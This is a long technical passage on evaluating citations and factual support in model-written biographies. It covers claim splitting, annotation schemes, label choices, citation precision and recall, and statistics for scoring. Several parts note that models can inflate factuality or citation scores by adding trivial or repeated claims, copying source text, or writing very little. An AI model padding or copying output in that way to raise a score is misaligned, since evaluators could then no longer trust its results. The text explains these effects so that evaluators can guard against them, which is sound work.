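Biographies need particular care with sentences that sound like opinion. "Colleagues regarded him as corrupt" reports what other people thought, and it could do serious harm if the model made it up. It needs a source, even though nobody can measure corruption the way they can check a date. When it is unclear whether a sentence needs a source, checking it is safer than leaving it out.

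### Repeated and trivial claims

Splitting also lets a model raise its score without adding information. A model can write that Wrede was an engineer, worked in engineering and had an engineering career, and get credit for three supported claims that repeat one fact. It can also add trivial claims, such as that he was a person who lived in Finland.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, trained a small model to write biographies full of obvious or repeated statements, and both kinds scored far higher on FActScore than ordinary ones. Their remedy, Core, selects which claims to count. It gives each claim *i* a weight *wᵢ* and chooses the set that

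maximises Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, with *xᵢ* + *xⱼ* ≤ 1 whenever claim *i* implies claim *j* or the reverse,

where *xᵢ* is 1 for a claim that Core keeps and 0 for one that it drops. The constraint removes repetition, because Core can't keep two claims if one follows from the other. A further condition limits how many of the chosen claims may fail to follow from the text they came from.

Core weights claims so that trivial ones count for little. It uses a list of statements that are true of almost any subject of a biography, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A model estimates the probability *p* of the claim given each statement, and the weight is the smallest value of −log *p*. A claim that follows almost automatically from one of the statements has a probability close to 1 and therefore a weight close to 0. Among several versions of a claim about the astronaut Michael Collins, Core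 would select the one saying that he was Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 over "Michael Collins was a pilot".

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Full of obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Full of repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Core changes the score much less when nobody has tried to inflate the text. When Wanner and colleagues applied it to their plain split claims, the average number of claims per biography fell from 43 to 24, but the score only fell from 33.0% to 32.3%. Core also missed some repetition, leaving several versions of "Dr. Dre was a rapper" in one biography.

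When checking citations, the evaluator should remove duplicate claims only if they cite the same source. If a biography mentions Wrede's birthplace twice and cites a different page each time, the two claims state the same fact, but either citation could fail to support it. Core's selection of specific claims can also hide which detail was wrong, so it is better to judge all the claims first and use Core only when calculating the score.

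### Tracing one detail to its source

Sometimes a reader wants to check only one detail, such as the year of Wrede's appointment. In *LAQuer*, Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this. The reader highlights some words, a language model rewrites them as a standalone claim, and a second step finds the source passages that support it. If the original text has citations, the search can start with the cited sources.

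Hirsch and colleagues simulated the highlighting on news summaries and long answers to questions. Without it, a reader would have had to search about 1,700 words of source documents per summary and 4,600 per answer, not counting common words such as "the". When a language model picked out the passages, those counts fell to 32 and 38.

The short passages selected as evidence often left out something the reader needed. In a hand check of 20 examples of each kind, the full documents supported about 91% of the claims from both summaries and answers, but the selected passages supported only 39% of those from summaries and 60% of those from answers. The passages often omitted the wider subject. For example, one listed the issues at a confirmation hearing but didn't show that the hearing was for the Supreme Court.

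In a biography, the equivalent would be a passage saying "he took up the post in 1987" without the earlier sentence that names the man and the post. LAQuer can show an evaluator where to start reading, but if the passage it finds doesn't support the claim, the evaluator still has to look through the rest of the page before marking the claim as unsupported.

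## Judging support by hand

Once each claim has its citations, someone has to read the cited pages and decide whether they support the claim. The people who do this for a study are called annotators. How often they disagree depends on what they can see, what the evaluator asks them and which answers they may give.

### What annotators see and answer

Rashkin and colleagues ask annotators two yes-or-no questions. Annotators first read the model's text without its source and decide whether they can understand all of it. If they can, they see the source and decide whether it fully supports everything in the text.

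The order in which annotators read the source and the model's text matters, because knowing the source can make them overlook what the text leaves out. An annotator who has just read a source profile of Tomas Wrede, the invented engineer, may see "he succeeded her in 1987" in the model's biography and fill in both names without noticing that the biography never gave them. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial for keeping annotators strict about unclear text.

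In the second step, annotators ignore whether the text answers the user's question. They can flag an item as impossible to judge, for example because the source is too short to show what it is about. Five people judged each item, and the majority decided.

The annotators had no background in linguistics, so they started with a pilot of 50 to 100 items and wrote a reason for every verdict. The researchers ruled on the difficult cases and added the recurring ones to the guidelines. Judging an answer from a conversation took over six minutes on average in the pilot, but 73 seconds by the end, when annotators no longer had to write reasons. News summaries still took more than four minutes each, and biographies that cite long articles will probably take closer to four minutes than to 73 seconds.

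One verdict on a whole passage doesn't show which citation failed. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) therefore showed annotators one highlighted sentence at a time beside its cited sources. Annotators first decided whether the sources together supported all the information in the sentence. They then ticked each citation whose source supported at least some of it, a test taken from Liu and colleagues' study of AI search engines. If a sentence about Wrede's birthplace and career cites a profile that covers only his career, annotators should answer no to the first question but still tick the profile.

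The interface also highlighted the cited passage in each source, but annotators had to consider the surrounding text too. Sometimes the support was in the next sentence. In other cases, the context showed that an exact quotation was misleading. One answer about lithium accurately quoted the sentence "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production" from a source. In the source, "these uses" were products such as batteries and heat-resistant glass, but in the answer the phrase seemed to refer to the process of isolating the metal.

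Yue and colleagues (2023) introduced AttrScore, which uses three labels instead of a yes or no. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as judging each citation separately. A citation is "attributable" if the source supports the statement, "contradictory" if the two conflict, and "extrapolatory" if the statement goes beyond the source.

Xu and colleagues argue that support alone is too narrow a test. In one of their examples, a science-fiction film script supports a sentence about inertia, so the citation passes, although a physics book would be a better source. Their own annotators read the user's question, the full answer and up to ten passages that the search component retrieved, including the ones the model didn't cite. They then work through each sentence in three steps:

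1. They classify where the sentence came from: the user's question, the retrieved passages, earlier sentences in the answer, or the model's own knowledge.
2. If it came from the retrieved passages, they correct its citations. They can delete a citation that is misleading, redundant or weaker than another available source. They can add one to supply missing evidence, replace a weaker source or make the sentence more credible.
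3. They rate the original citations from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent).

| Scheme | What the annotator sees | What the annotator decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | The text alone, then the text and its source | Whether the text is understandable, then whether the source supports all of it | Yes or no at each step, or a flag |
| Worledge and colleagues | The answer with one sentence highlighted, and the cited sources | Whether the sources together support the sentence, and which citations help | Yes or no, then a tick for each useful citation |
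| AttrScore | A statement and one cited source | How the source relates to the statement | Attributable, extrapolatory or contradictory |
| Xu and colleagues | The question, the answer and all retrieved passages | Where the sentence came from, how to correct its citations, and how good they were | Four origins, six kinds of edit, and a rating from 1 to 5 |

The last scheme has a serious drawback for biographies. Suppose a model writes that Wrede went to prison for fraud, and none of the retrieved passages mention it. Annotators should classify the sentence as the model's own knowledge and skip the other two steps, so it doesn't affect the score even if it has a citation. That may be reasonable when measuring how well a model chooses among its sources, but it would exclude the most dangerous sentences in a biography. The scheme also needs every retrieved passage, but commercial search engines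 usually show only the cited ones. It is expensive too, as Xu and colleagues paid $31.50 to have three people judge one answer.

### Two labels, three labels or a scale

The main advantage of using only two labels is that annotators have less to disagree about. Min and colleagues avoided a "partly supported" label because its definition may be subjective, which can lead to low agreement.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *MedCite*. They label support for medical answers as full, partial or none, and cite an earlier fact-checking study in which the evidence only partly supported 62.4% of medical claims. Min and colleagues also found partial support to be common in biographies, where 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. But splitting sentences into claims removes most of the need for a middle label, because each claim can be marked supported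 or unsupported on its own.

A scale can cover more than support, including redundant citations and poor sources, but the same number can have different causes. In Xu and colleagues' guidelines, a 3 may mean that an important citation is missing or that several are unnecessary. Annotators also made little use of the middle of the scale, giving 62.0% of sentences a 5 and 10.3% a 1. A scale may be fine for comparing the overall quality of two systems' citations, but anyone who wants to correct a biography will learn more from the edits.

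Two labels also don't distinguish a claim the source doesn't mention from one it contradicts. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues' guidelines, an answer dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904", but the source gives only the year. In another, an answer credits Michael Jordan with four All-Star MVP awards, but the source gives him three. Both answers get a "no", although only the second contradicts its source.

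For claims about people, it helps to distinguish sources that contradict a claim from sources that don't address it, because they call for different corrections. If the model wrote that Wrede was born in 1946 and the cited page gives 1948, an editor can correct the year from that page. If the page has no birth year, the editor has to find another source or delete the claim. A contradiction is also evidence that the claim is false, while missing information usually isn't. Counting claims that the source doesn't address as failures can also lower a score considerably, as it did for Saeed and Razniewski's model-written encyclopedia articles.

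An invented crime will usually be labelled "not mentioned" rather than "contradicted", since few profiles say which crimes their subjects didn't commit. It is therefore risky to treat "not mentioned" as a milder failure. Xu and colleagues tested a version of AttrScore that gave each extrapolatory citation half a point, so a model could get half credit for inventing a conviction and citing a page that doesn't mention it.

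A source that is meant to be complete can contradict a claim by omission. If a page lists every city engineer of Tampere since 1900 and Wrede isn't among them, it contradicts the claim that he held the post in 1987. A list of "selected works" isn't meant to be complete, so it doesn't contradict the claim that he designed a bridge it leaves out.

When text about a person has been split into individual claims, the best basic labels seem to be "supported", "not mentioned" and "contradicted", with uncheckable claims recorded separately. An evaluator can merge "not mentioned" and "contradicted" later, but would have to reread all the sources to separate them.

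### How far annotators agree

Many studies measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. The ranges for Rashkin and colleagues cover four sets of texts.

| Study | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Is the text understandable? | Alpha 0.46–0.91 |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Does the source fully support it? | Alpha 0.69–0.79 |
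| Xu and colleagues | Where did the sentence come from? | Alpha 0.98 |
| Xu and colleagues | How good are its citations, from 1 to 5? | Alpha 0.77 |
| Min and colleagues | Is the claim supported, not supported or irrelevant? | 91% of labels |

Walden and colleagues' annotators judged Wikipedia biographies on a scale from −1 to 1 and reached an alpha of only about 0.54. We can't tell from these figures which scheme is best, because the annotators judged different texts.

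Min and colleagues' 91% isn't comparable with the alphas either, because it includes agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Their annotators agreed on 88% of labels for PerplexityAI. About 71% of that system's claims were supported, 12% were not supported and 16% were irrelevant. Two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree about 55% of the time, so kappa is roughly (0.88 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or 0.73. The same calculation for InstructGPT, where annotators agreed on 96% of labels, gives about 0.93. Both results are approximate, because only a tenth of the data had two annotators and its mix of labels may have differed. Still, they suggest that the gap in agreement between the two systems is larger than the raw percentages imply.

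Min and colleagues also looked at why their annotators disagreed:

| Reason | Share of disagreements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different readings of the facts | 21% | Whether Gerhard Fischer is an "inventor", when he patented a metal detector but someone else had invented one earlier |
| Subjective claim | 21% | Chadwick Boseman "became an African American pioneer" |
| Likely but not stated | 16% | The cricketer Jack Leach "has since become" a member of England's Test team, when the starting date is unclear |
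| Different strictness | 11% | Leach made his debut "in March 2018", when the text dates his call-up but not the match |
| Inconsistent Wikipedia pages | 5% | Two starting years for the same ambassador |
| Two people with similar names | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |
| Annotator's mistake | 21% | Missing a fact that appears only in a table on another page |

The first four rows, about 70% of the total, are cases where careful readers could reasonably differ. Only about a fifth were plain mistakes. Written rulings on the debatable cases would therefore help more than telling annotators to concentrate harder.

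Annotators can also agree with each other and still be too lenient. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, two of the researchers judged 50 conversational answers and settled their differences by discussion. Agreement on whether the source supported the answer was higher among the annotators (alpha = 0.76) than between the annotators and the researchers (alpha = 0.54). The researchers tended to be stricter. Most of their disagreements with the annotators were about names, such as whether a passage about "Mayer" was clearly about the musician John Mayer.

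Another answer named Ann Veneman, but its source referred to her only as "she" and "Veneman". Three of the five annotators rejected the answer and two accepted it. Showing annotators the page title and the full article would settle many such cases, because a surname is enough if the title identifies the person. Keeping the individual votes also makes sense, since a majority verdict makes a three-to-two split look the same as a unanimous decision.

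### Rulings for hard cases in biographies

Some difficult cases come up so often in biographies that an evaluator should settle them before judging starts. Rashkin and colleagues ask whether the source would agree with the interpretation, a useful test they borrow from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR. This test and their rule against changing even slight details lead to fairly strict rulings, which seem appropriate when a mistake could damage someone's reputation.

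A source may give a person's age but not the year of birth. Suppose a profile from June 1987 describes Wrede as 39. He must have been born between June 1947 and June 1948, so the profile is compatible with "born in 1948" but doesn't support it. It supports "born in 1947 or 1948" and contradicts "born in 1950". Annotators should accept a calculated age or date only if the source rules out every alternative.

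Criminal accusations need particular care. An article reporting that prosecutors accused Wrede of taking bribes doesn't support the sentence "Wrede was convicted of taking bribes". The conviction is "not mentioned" if the article ends with the charge, and "contradicted" if the article also reports his acquittal.

A sentence that mentions only the accusation is harder to judge when the article also reports the acquittal. The accusation is in the article, but a reader of the biography could easily assume that Wrede was guilty or that the case was still open. Under Rashkin and colleagues' guidelines, text that lacks important context fails, so this sentence should fail unless the biography mentions the acquittal nearby. Neither "not mentioned" nor "contradicted" describes the problem, so it needs its own label, such as "misleading". To apply that label, annotators have to see the surrounding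 biography as well as the split claim.

Small changes in wording can also take credit away from someone else. If a page names Wrede and Aino Salmi, another invented engineer, as co-founders of a firm, it supports "Wrede was one of the founders" and contradicts "Wrede was the founder". "Wrede founded the firm" is a close call, because people often say that about one of several founders, but it is safer to fail it because a reader would probably conclude that he did it alone. If the page instead calls Wrede "the founder", the claim that he was "one of the founders" fails too, because the page gives no reason to think he had a partner.

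Occupations raise a similar problem. Min and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether Boseman was "a producer", because he had produced one music video. Annotators should accept "Boseman produced a music video", but they should accept "Boseman was a producer" only if the source describes him that way.

A source supports a superlative only if it covers all the competitors. Rashkin and colleagues accept the statement that Albanians are the largest ethnic group in Gjilan, a town in Kosovo, because the source table gives the size of each group. A complete table of Finnish bridges and their lengths could likewise support the claim that Wrede designed the longest one, but a page with only the length of his bridge could not. The category in the claim must also match the one in the source. One dispute in Min and colleagues' study was over the claim that a building was the first in Edmonton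 with a certificate from LEED, a rating system for green buildings. Wikipedia described it as the first project in the city to achieve LEED Gold. Another building could have earned a lower grade earlier, so the claim should fail.

A model may describe a former office in the present tense, so the evaluator has to check the date of the source. Under Rashkin and colleagues' definition, "Wrede is city engineer of Tampere" is a claim about the time when the model wrote it. An article from 1995 can show that he held the post then, but not that he holds it in 2026. The claim is "contradicted" if the cited page names his successor, and "not mentioned" if the page is merely old. A current staff list on the city's website that includes him should count as support as of the day the evaluator saved it. For recent news articles, the evaluator has to choose a maximum age, such as one year, and apply it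 to everyone.

Finally, some facts follow only from two passages together. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a claim about someone's maternal grandfather, where one source names the person's mother and another names the mother's father. AttrScore, which judges each citation separately, would probably label both as extrapolatory. Even annotators who are asked which citations help may reject both if they expect each source to prove part of the sentence by itself. A better test is to count a citation as helpful if removing it would leave the claim unsupported.

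Annotators should accept such a combination only if both passages are clearly about the same mother, since a shared name isn't enough. They should reject it if the model cited only one of the two sources, even if they know where to find the other.

Some cases will remain debatable whatever the rulings. When Rashkin and colleagues judged their sample, they marked such items as "either option acceptable". An evaluator can do the same and calculate the result twice, counting those claims first as supported and then as unsupported, to see how much the result depends on them.

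## Turning judgments into scores

An evaluator who has labelled every claim can calculate a percentage score by counting sentences, claims or citations. The same labels can give one biography a score of 50% or 83%, depending on which the evaluator counts.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues defined two measures for their study of AI search engines. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a source that are fully supported by the sources they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence.

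Describing a model takes both recall and precision, because a model can do well on one while failing the other. A model that cited dozens of pages after every sentence would probably have high recall, but most of its citations would be useless. A model that gave a citation for only one sentence, copied from the cited page, would have 100% precision and recall close to zero.

For recall, Liu and colleagues count almost every sentence as needing a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. The main exceptions are questions to the user and a chatbot's remarks about itself. For precision, they use the formula

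citation precision = (*F* + *P*) ÷ *N*

where *N* is the number of citations and *F* is the number whose source supports the whole sentence. *P* is the number whose source supports only part of it, but these count only if the sentence's sources support all of it together and none does so alone. If two pages each confirm half of a sentence, both citations therefore count. If a sentence cites only one page and that page confirms half of it, the citation doesn't count.

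In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built similar measures into ALCE, a benchmark that scores cited answers with an entailment model instead of annotators. A sentence has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, support it. Otherwise its recall is 0.

ALCE's precision depends on a test for irrelevant citations. A citation is irrelevant if both of these are true:

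- The source doesn't support the sentence by itself.
- Without this source, the sentence's other sources still support it.

A citation counts towards precision if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. The recall requirement is needed because the test for irrelevance doesn't work on unsupported sentences. If a sentence's only citation is a useless page, removing that page leaves nothing to support the sentence, so the second condition for irrelevance is false and the citation would pass as relevant.

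If several sources each support the whole sentence, they all count. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because human writers often cite more than one source to be convincing, and readers may welcome the extra sources for important claims.

### One biography, four scores

The table shows a complete biography of Tomas Wrede, the invented engineer, with six sentences and seven citations.

| Sentence | Sources cited | What a reader finds there | Supported claims |
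|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas Wrede was born in Turku in 1948. | 1 | The place and the year | 2 of 2 |
| He studied engineering in Helsinki and founded a firm with Aino Salmi. | 2 and 3 | His studies in source 2, the firm in source 3 | 2 of 2 |
| He was city engineer of Tampere and took up the post in 1987. | 4 | The post, but with 1991 as the starting year | 1 of 2 |
| He designed a footbridge in Oulu and won a prize for it. | 5 | The footbridge, but no prize | 1 of 2 |
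| He retired in 2010. | 6 and 7 | His retirement in source 6, nothing about him in source 7 | 1 of 1 |
| He later went to prison for fraud. | None | | 0 of 1 |

These labels produce four quite different scores:

| Measure | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a citation | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Supported claims | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Citation precision | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Citation recall | 3 of 6 | 50% |

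Only citations 1, 2, 3 and 6 count towards precision. Sources 2 and 3 both count because the second sentence needs both. Sources 4 and 5 don't count because each confirms only half of its sentence and nothing confirms the other half. Source 7 is irrelevant by ALCE's test because it doesn't support its sentence and source 6 does. Only the first, second and fifth sentences count towards recall, since the others lack full support.

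The share of supported claims measures how much of the biography a reader could confirm, and citation recall measures the share of sentences they could confirm in full. Citation precision doesn't cover uncited sentences. If the model had left out the prison sentence, recall would rise from 50% to 60% and the share of supported claims from 70% to 78%, but precision would stay at 57%. An evaluator who reported only precision would miss the most damaging statement in the biography.

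The 70% also depends on the evaluator splitting the third sentence into two claims, that Wrede held the post and that he took it up in 1987. If the evaluator used only the claim with the date, the score would be 6 of 9, or 67%.

The precision rules of Liu and colleagues and of ALCE give the same result for this biography, but they can differ. Suppose the second sentence cited two pages about Wrede's studies and one about the firm. Liu and colleagues would count all three citations. ALCE's rule would count only the one about the firm, because each page about his studies can be replaced by the other and is therefore irrelevant. An editor who deleted both irrelevant citations would leave his studies without a source. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic method gives lower precision than human judges do because it can't detect partial support.

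Other studies use the same names for different calculations. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) examines a benchmark in which citation recall is the share of claims with full support, and a citation that only partly supports a claim still counts towards precision. Counting claims instead of sentences would raise Wrede's citation recall from 50% to 70%, and counting every citation that supports at least part of its sentence would raise his precision from 57% to 86%. Anyone comparing published scores should check how each one was calculated.

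### The search engines of 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, but the study didn't focus on biographies. A team of 34 annotators judged the answers. The table also gives citation F1, which combines precision and recall by taking their harmonic mean:

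F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Queries not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 70.9% | Under 0.5% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 22.7% |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 70.6% | Under 0.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 18.9% | Under 0.5% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 57.6% | |

Researchers often quote the averages, which mean that about half of the sentences had full support and a quarter of the citations didn't help support their sentences. But YouChat's low recall brought the average down considerably, and the other three systems averaged 65% recall. Bing Chat and Perplexity have almost equal F1 scores, although about 10% of Bing Chat's citations didn't help support their sentences, compared with 27% of Perplexity's. It is better to report precision and recall separately,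 since readers can calculate F1 from them.

The annotators also rated how useful each answer seemed, and this ranking was nearly the reverse of the ranking by precision. Bing Chat, with the highest precision, got the lowest average rating (4.34 out of 5), and YouChat got the highest (4.62). Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because systems with high precision copied more closely from their sources, even when the copied text didn't answer the question. Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, but copying can clearly inflate citation scores. Gao and colleagues found that copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing that result gets almost perfect citation scores. A two-sentence biography made this way would score equally well, however much of the person's life it left out.

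These 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q, a system of agents that writes research reports, and measured a citation recall of 64.5% and a precision of 87.6%. Adding citation guidance to its instructions raised these to 69.6% and 91.0%, although the margins of error overlap. The questions and judging differed from those used in 2023, so the comparison can't show how much AI systems in general have improved.

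### How measuring choices move the score

Even with a fixed formula, the score depends on how the evaluator collects the claims and the evidence. Amatya and colleagues measured several effects of these choices while comparing five training methods meant to make models more accurate. They applied each method to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored about 490 biographies from each trained version and from the original.

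The scoring tool VeriScore extracts verifiable claims and compares each one with ten web search results. It therefore measures factual precision rather than citation quality, but checking citations involves most of the same choices.

| Choice | Effect on biographies |
|---|---|
| Using the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Precision fell by about 20 points |
| Leaving out claims irrelevant to the request | Precision fell by 4 to 7 points |
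| Extracting the claims a second time | Fewer than half of responses gave an identical list of claims |
| Changing the number of claims expected in a full answer | A combined score moved by more than 10 points |

The drops in precision occurred in the versions that wrote at length, but no trained version differed from the original model by more than about 7 points when the evaluators used web search and no filter.

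The original model's precision was 35% when its claims were checked against web search results, but 14% when they were checked against Wikipedia. The ranking of the models changed too. Two trained versions scored slightly below the original model with web search but above it with Wikipedia, one of them by a statistically significant margin. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the choice of evidence by adding the same number of points to every score.

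**Relevance.** An off-topic sentence with a good citation raises both precision and recall in a citation check. VeriScore has the same weakness. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one trained version of a model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. VeriScore marked claims such as "Garden designers consider the soil type when designing gardens" as supported. For each version that wrote at length, between 36% and 46% of its biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, and some training methods reward a model for writing them.

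VeriScore sometimes extracted fragments or duplicate claims. For the singer Mindy Smith, it counted bare song titles as supported claims. For Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, it counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two claims. To compare two judges or two sources of evidence, an evaluator should extract the claims once and use the same list throughout. That isn't possible when comparing two models, because each model writes its own text, but extracting the claims several times would at least show how much the score varies.

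Some benchmarks use "recall" to mean the number of supported claims divided by an expected number, *K*, with a maximum of 1. This measure is unrelated to citations. The benchmarks combine it with precision into a score called F1@*K*. Because *K* is often the median number of claims across all the models compared, adding a model that makes many claims can lower the other models' scores. For the same biographies by the original model, F1@*K* was 44% with a *K* of 5 and 33% with a *K* of 29.

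Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand, 200 of them from biographies, without seeing the automatic labels. Both thought that 24 weren't claims. They agreed on 78% of the verdicts about web support (Cohen's kappa 0.50). Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

VeriScore therefore probably underestimates precision. If the same rates held for all the original model's biographies, the web evidence would support about 57% of their claims, not 35%. This estimate is rough because the sample also included answers to general questions and had a deliberately balanced mix of labels, and because the 97% and 65% leave out claims on which the two annotators disagreed.

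The relevance filter had a similar bias. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim as relevant, but with only 55% of its decisions to remove one as irrelevant. The true effect of leaving out irrelevant claims is therefore probably smaller than 4 to 7 points.

### Averaging by person or by claim

To combine the results for many people, an evaluator can calculate a score for each biography and average those scores, as FActScore does, or pool all the claims and calculate one score. In the earlier FActScore example, one biography had 20 supported claims out of 40 and the other had 9 out of 10. Averaging by person gives 70%, but pooling gives 29 out of 50, or 58%, because the longer biography has four times as much weight.

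Pooling can lower or raise the score. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which doesn't cover biographies, reports scores about 3 points lower when pooled than when averaged by question, with the models in the same order. Pooling would raise the score in Amatya and colleagues' study. The original model wrote an average of 27.6 claims per biography, and web search supported 12.0 of them. Pooling would therefore give about 43%, while their average by biography is 35%. Biographies with more claims evidently did better, and those with no claims counted as zero.

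Models probably write more about famous people, so pooling claims gives those people more influence on the result. Averaging by person is the better main score for biographies because an error about a town councillor matters as much to her as one about a film star matters to him. The pooled score is still worth reporting because it shows how often a randomly chosen claim would fail. The same choice arises for citation recall and precision, with sentences or citations in place of claims.

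### Confidence intervals by person

Claims in the same biography tend to be right or wrong together. If a model confuses a swimmer with a footballer of the same name, it may get 30 claims wrong through a single mistake. Treating those as 30 independent observations makes the result look more certain than it is.

Survey researchers measure this problem with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

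design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the average number of claims per person and *ρ* is the correlation between claims about the same person. The design effect shows how many times larger the variance is than it would be for independent claims. The confidence interval widens by its square root.

Suppose an evaluator checks 30 claims about each of 100 people and finds that 70% are supported. If all 3,000 claims were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±1.6 points. If claims about the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 6.8, so the interval is about 2.6 times as wide, or ±4.3 points. The 3,000 claims provide as much information as about 440 independent ones.

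In practice, an evaluator doesn't have to estimate the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error that uses the scores directly:

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/*N*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) )

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *N* is the total number of claims, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different claims, *i* and *j*, about the same person. If the scores in those pairs are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the result is close to SE₀. If claims about the same person always get the same score, each person counts as one observation.

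A method that works for almost any score, including citation precision, is to resample people:

1. Draw people at random from the sample until there are as many as in the original. The same person can come up more than once.
2. Keep all the claims and citations of each person drawn, and recalculate the score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

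*It's All Training* (2026) used 10,000 such resamples when checking what models wrote about 500 Wikipedia subjects. To compare two models that wrote about the same people, the evaluator should score both on each draw and record the difference. *DeepFact* (2026) did this with research reports, drawing whole reports 20,000 times, but it had only 15 reports to draw from, and more resamples can't make up for a small sample.

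*GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for the standard methods, because intervals based on fewer tend to be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against the standard formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points, and shows that they can fail when questions come in groups. Claims in biographies are grouped by person, so the relevant count is the number of people, not claims. FActScore has 183 people, or about 37 for each of its five levels of fame, so even that sample is a little small for separate results by level.

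### Claim counts and refusals

A model can get a high percentage by writing very little. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the version with the highest precision on biographies scored 37%, slightly above the original model's 35%. But its biographies were typically one short sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims per person, compared with 12 for the original model.

Responses with no claims also need a scoring rule, because zero out of zero has no percentage. Amatya and colleagues score such a response as 0%. On general questions, the same terse version scored 10% under that rule and 78% when they left those responses out.

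Refusals cause a similar problem, even when the evaluator thinks they don't affect the score. *It's All Training* asked a model about 600 Wikipedia subjects that were missing from its training articles, about a quarter of them people. The model declined to answer for 67% of them. When it did answer, its precision was 62%, not counting claims that the evidence couldn't settle. Including the refusals raised this to 77%, because the automatic splitter extracted claims from them too. Many of these claims were about the model's own knowledge, and most of those that could be settled passed. An evaluator should therefore identify refusals before splitting the text into claims.

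The way refusals are counted can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model writes about all 100 people in a sample and averages 60%, while another writes about only 50 of them and averages 80% with refusals left out. Counting refusals as zero would lower the second model's average to 40%. Neither method suits every purpose, because declining to write about an obscure private person may be the best response, while declining to write about a Beatle is a failure. A fairer comparison uses only the people both models wrote about and reports each model's refusals separately, by level of fame.

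A complete result might read: "The model wrote about 85 of 100 people and declined for 15. Its biographies averaged 12 sentences, 30 claims and 14 citations. We could not check 4% of the claims. Averaged by person, citation recall was 50% (95% interval 45–55%) and citation precision was 57% (51–63%)."

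## Letting a model judge support, and checking the judge

Checking every claim by hand is slow and expensive, so most studies use a model instead. The model's false acceptance rate is the share of unsupported claims it marks as supported, and its false rejection rate is the share of supported claims it marks as unsupported. Without both rates, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from bad citations or a strict judge.

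### Three kinds of judge

| Judge | What it receives | What it returns | If the source is too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, as in ALCE | The sentence, and all its cited passages joined together | 1 for supported, 0 for unsupported | It may lose part of the text |
| Small dedicated checker, such as MiniCheck | One claim and one chunk of the source | A score from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as supported | It scores each chunk separately and keeps the highest score |
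| Prompted LLM judge | Written instructions, the claim and the text of the page | A label, often with a reason | The evaluator has to cut or split the page |

An entailment model decides whether one text follows from another. ALCE uses one called TRUE, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) describes as an 11-billion-parameter language model trained further on a collection of entailment data sets. Gao and colleagues compared its judgments with human ones and found that it was 85.1% accurate on citation recall. It identified 82.3% of the sentences whose citations were insufficient, so its false acceptance rate was about 18%. Its accuracy on citation precision was lower, at 77.6%.

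Joining the cited passages lets the model combine facts from several sources, but the result can be longer than the model can read. *ALiiCE* (2024) includes such a case and warns that the model may then miss evidence or lose it among irrelevant text. A single long newspaper profile could cause the same problem.

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced small models that only check claims against documents. The best of them has 770 million parameters, and GPT-4 wrote much of its training data. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote a document in which every fact in the claim took two sentences to support, then a version missing one of those sentences. In one example, a stadium used to hold 1,500 people and a renovation doubled its capacity, which together support the claim that it holds 3,000. Without the sentence about the renovation, the document no longer supports the claim. Pairs like this teach the model to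 notice when a single fact is missing.

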